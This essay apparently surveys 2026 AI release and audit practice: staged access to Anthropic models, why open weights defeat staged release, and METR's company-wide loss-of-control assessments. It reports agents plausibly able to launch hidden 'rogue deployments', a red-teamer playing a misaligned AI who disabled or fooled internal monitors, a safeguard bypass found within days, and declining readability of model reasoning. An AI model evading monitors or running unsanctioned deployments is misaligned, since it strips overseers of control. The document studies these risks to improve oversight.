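No developer appears to have published a rule quite like this for its release tests. The closest practices are UK AISI's tiers, where worrying results lead to deeper testing, and Anthropic's extra analyses between Risk Reports. Neither automatically moves a release date.

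The developer also loses money with each extension, so it has a reason to keep evaluators away from anything that might cause one, for instance by capping their token budget. Better numbers won't fix this, so the agreement should set a minimum amount of testing as well as the triggers. It also needs a limit on extensions, so that testing doesn't become open-ended, and a rule for what happens at that limit, so that the developer can't simply wait out the last extension.

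### Project Glasswing

In a staged release, the investigation continues after the first users get access. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). These organisations were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned.

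The next stage, broader access, depended on whether Anthropic could build good enough safeguards rather than on a set date, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The company planned to try new safeguards first on an upcoming Opus model, which would do less damage if they failed.

The May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'.

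Anthropic already knew from its own tests that the model was good at finding vulnerabilities. Wider use showed that people couldn't fix them nearly as fast as the model found them. In a separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, the model flagged 6,202 vulnerabilities as serious. By late May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were real and serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious vulnerabilities to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious vulnerability took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report them more slowly.

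The count of 75 is a little unfair to the maintainers. Many were still within the usual 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some fix flaws without announcing it. Still, if a model is held back to give defenders a head start, the length of the delay should depend on how fast volunteers can fix their software, which no test of the model would reveal.

Glasswing had reached about 150 organisations by June, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*. On 9 June Anthropic moved to the next stage, releasing Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the partners. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) called this "a considerable step" for a company that had first thought such models too dangerous to release. A bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, though UK AISI had made progress towards one in a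 brief initial test.

By the third day of the public stage, Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic was unlikely to learn about this during the months of partner access, because the partners had permission to use the model's hacking skills and so had little reason to attack the filters. Users in an early stage often differ from those in the next, and the difference is especially large between vetted defenders and criminals.

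Anthropic built some continuing investigation into the release. It keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it also opened a programme for outside researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks, and it was setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. In October it moved the Glasswing partners into a larger scheme with three levels of access for security professionals.

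### Why weights can't go out in stages

A staged release works only if the developer can return to an earlier stage. Anthropic could cut off Fable 5 for every customer on 12 June because customers used it over the internet and never held a copy. If Anthropic had published the weights, anyone could have kept using the model.

METR distinguished between access and possession when discussing stolen models, but the distinction applies equally to models that a company gives away. People who have the weights can train away the refusals and run the model without filters. The developer can't see what they do with it, so it loses the evidence that a staged release is supposed to provide.

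A developer can still offer a model over the internet first and publish the weights later. The developer would learn about ordinary use, but not about what people could do after modifying the model. Testers have to find that out before publication by modifying it themselves, with as much skill and computing power as they expect an attacker to have. The safety margin must also be much larger than for a hosted model, where it only has to last until the next round of tests, after which the developer can add protections or withdraw the model. The margin for published weights has to cover every improvement in tools and training methods for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

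### Assessing whole companies at intervals

All of these arrangements still centre on one model and its release. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) instead set out a plan to periodically assess each company as a whole for the risk of losing control of its AI systems. METR ran the first exercise in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published its *Frontier Risk Report* on 19 May.

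METR reports that it got access to each company's most capable internal models and to private information such as how staff used them. It set the models open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own systems, and studied incidents and monitoring at the companies. According to its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), METR also prepared a private report for each company. Meyers writes in *A CEO Perspective on METR’s Frontier AI Risk Findings* that no company had the right to approve the conclusions.

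METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running through a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

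Because the exercise was broad, METR could state a limit on the risk without the caveats in its earlier work. METR thinks this approach is much more promising for assessing misalignment than testing single models at public release, since the danger depends on what a company's agents can access and who is monitoring them, and an evaluator who has only the model can't see either.

For part of this work, according to METR, one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the company's systems for monitoring AI agents. The researcher had access much like an employee's and, playing a misbehaving AI, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors didn't cover the researcher's own notes and brainstorming. METR thinks that if they had, they would have caught the attack almost immediately. It therefore thinks such an attack would be very hard for current models,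 which have to plan in writing that monitors can read.

Three weeks is about as long as METR had with GPT-5, but a tester outside the company could not have examined these systems at all. Staffing such visits seems manageable, since two three-week visits a year to each of four companies would take one person 24 weeks, plus preparation and writing. Persuading the companies is probably harder, because they take part voluntarily and have to trust an outsider with their security weaknesses.

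Periodic assessments leave gaps. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise from August to October 2026, four months after the first ended. In between, Anthropic released Fable 5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.6. METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 separately, using its older approach, before or around their release. METR seems to treat the periodic exercise as an addition to release testing, which is sensible because new models can be released at any time.

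*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) places such arrangements within four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that could rule out significant deception by the company. The first level is the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers. The second requires deeper access, less reliance on the company's word and a view of the whole organisation, and the paper calls for the leading companies to reach it soon. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so fully continuous auditing remains a research goal.

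In the meantime, auditors would combine three kinds of review. They would periodically examine what changes slowly, such as a company's safety culture, respond to events such as a new release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes daily. They would attach to each finding the conditions under which it holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions were no longer met.

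In its May report, METR expected monitoring to succeed partly because the most advanced models had to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems. By September, OpenAI had found a substantial decline in how much GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning could reveal about misbehaviour. Under a rule like the one Brundage and colleagues propose, that discovery alone could have justified reopening METR's conclusion about OpenAI before the next scheduled assessment.
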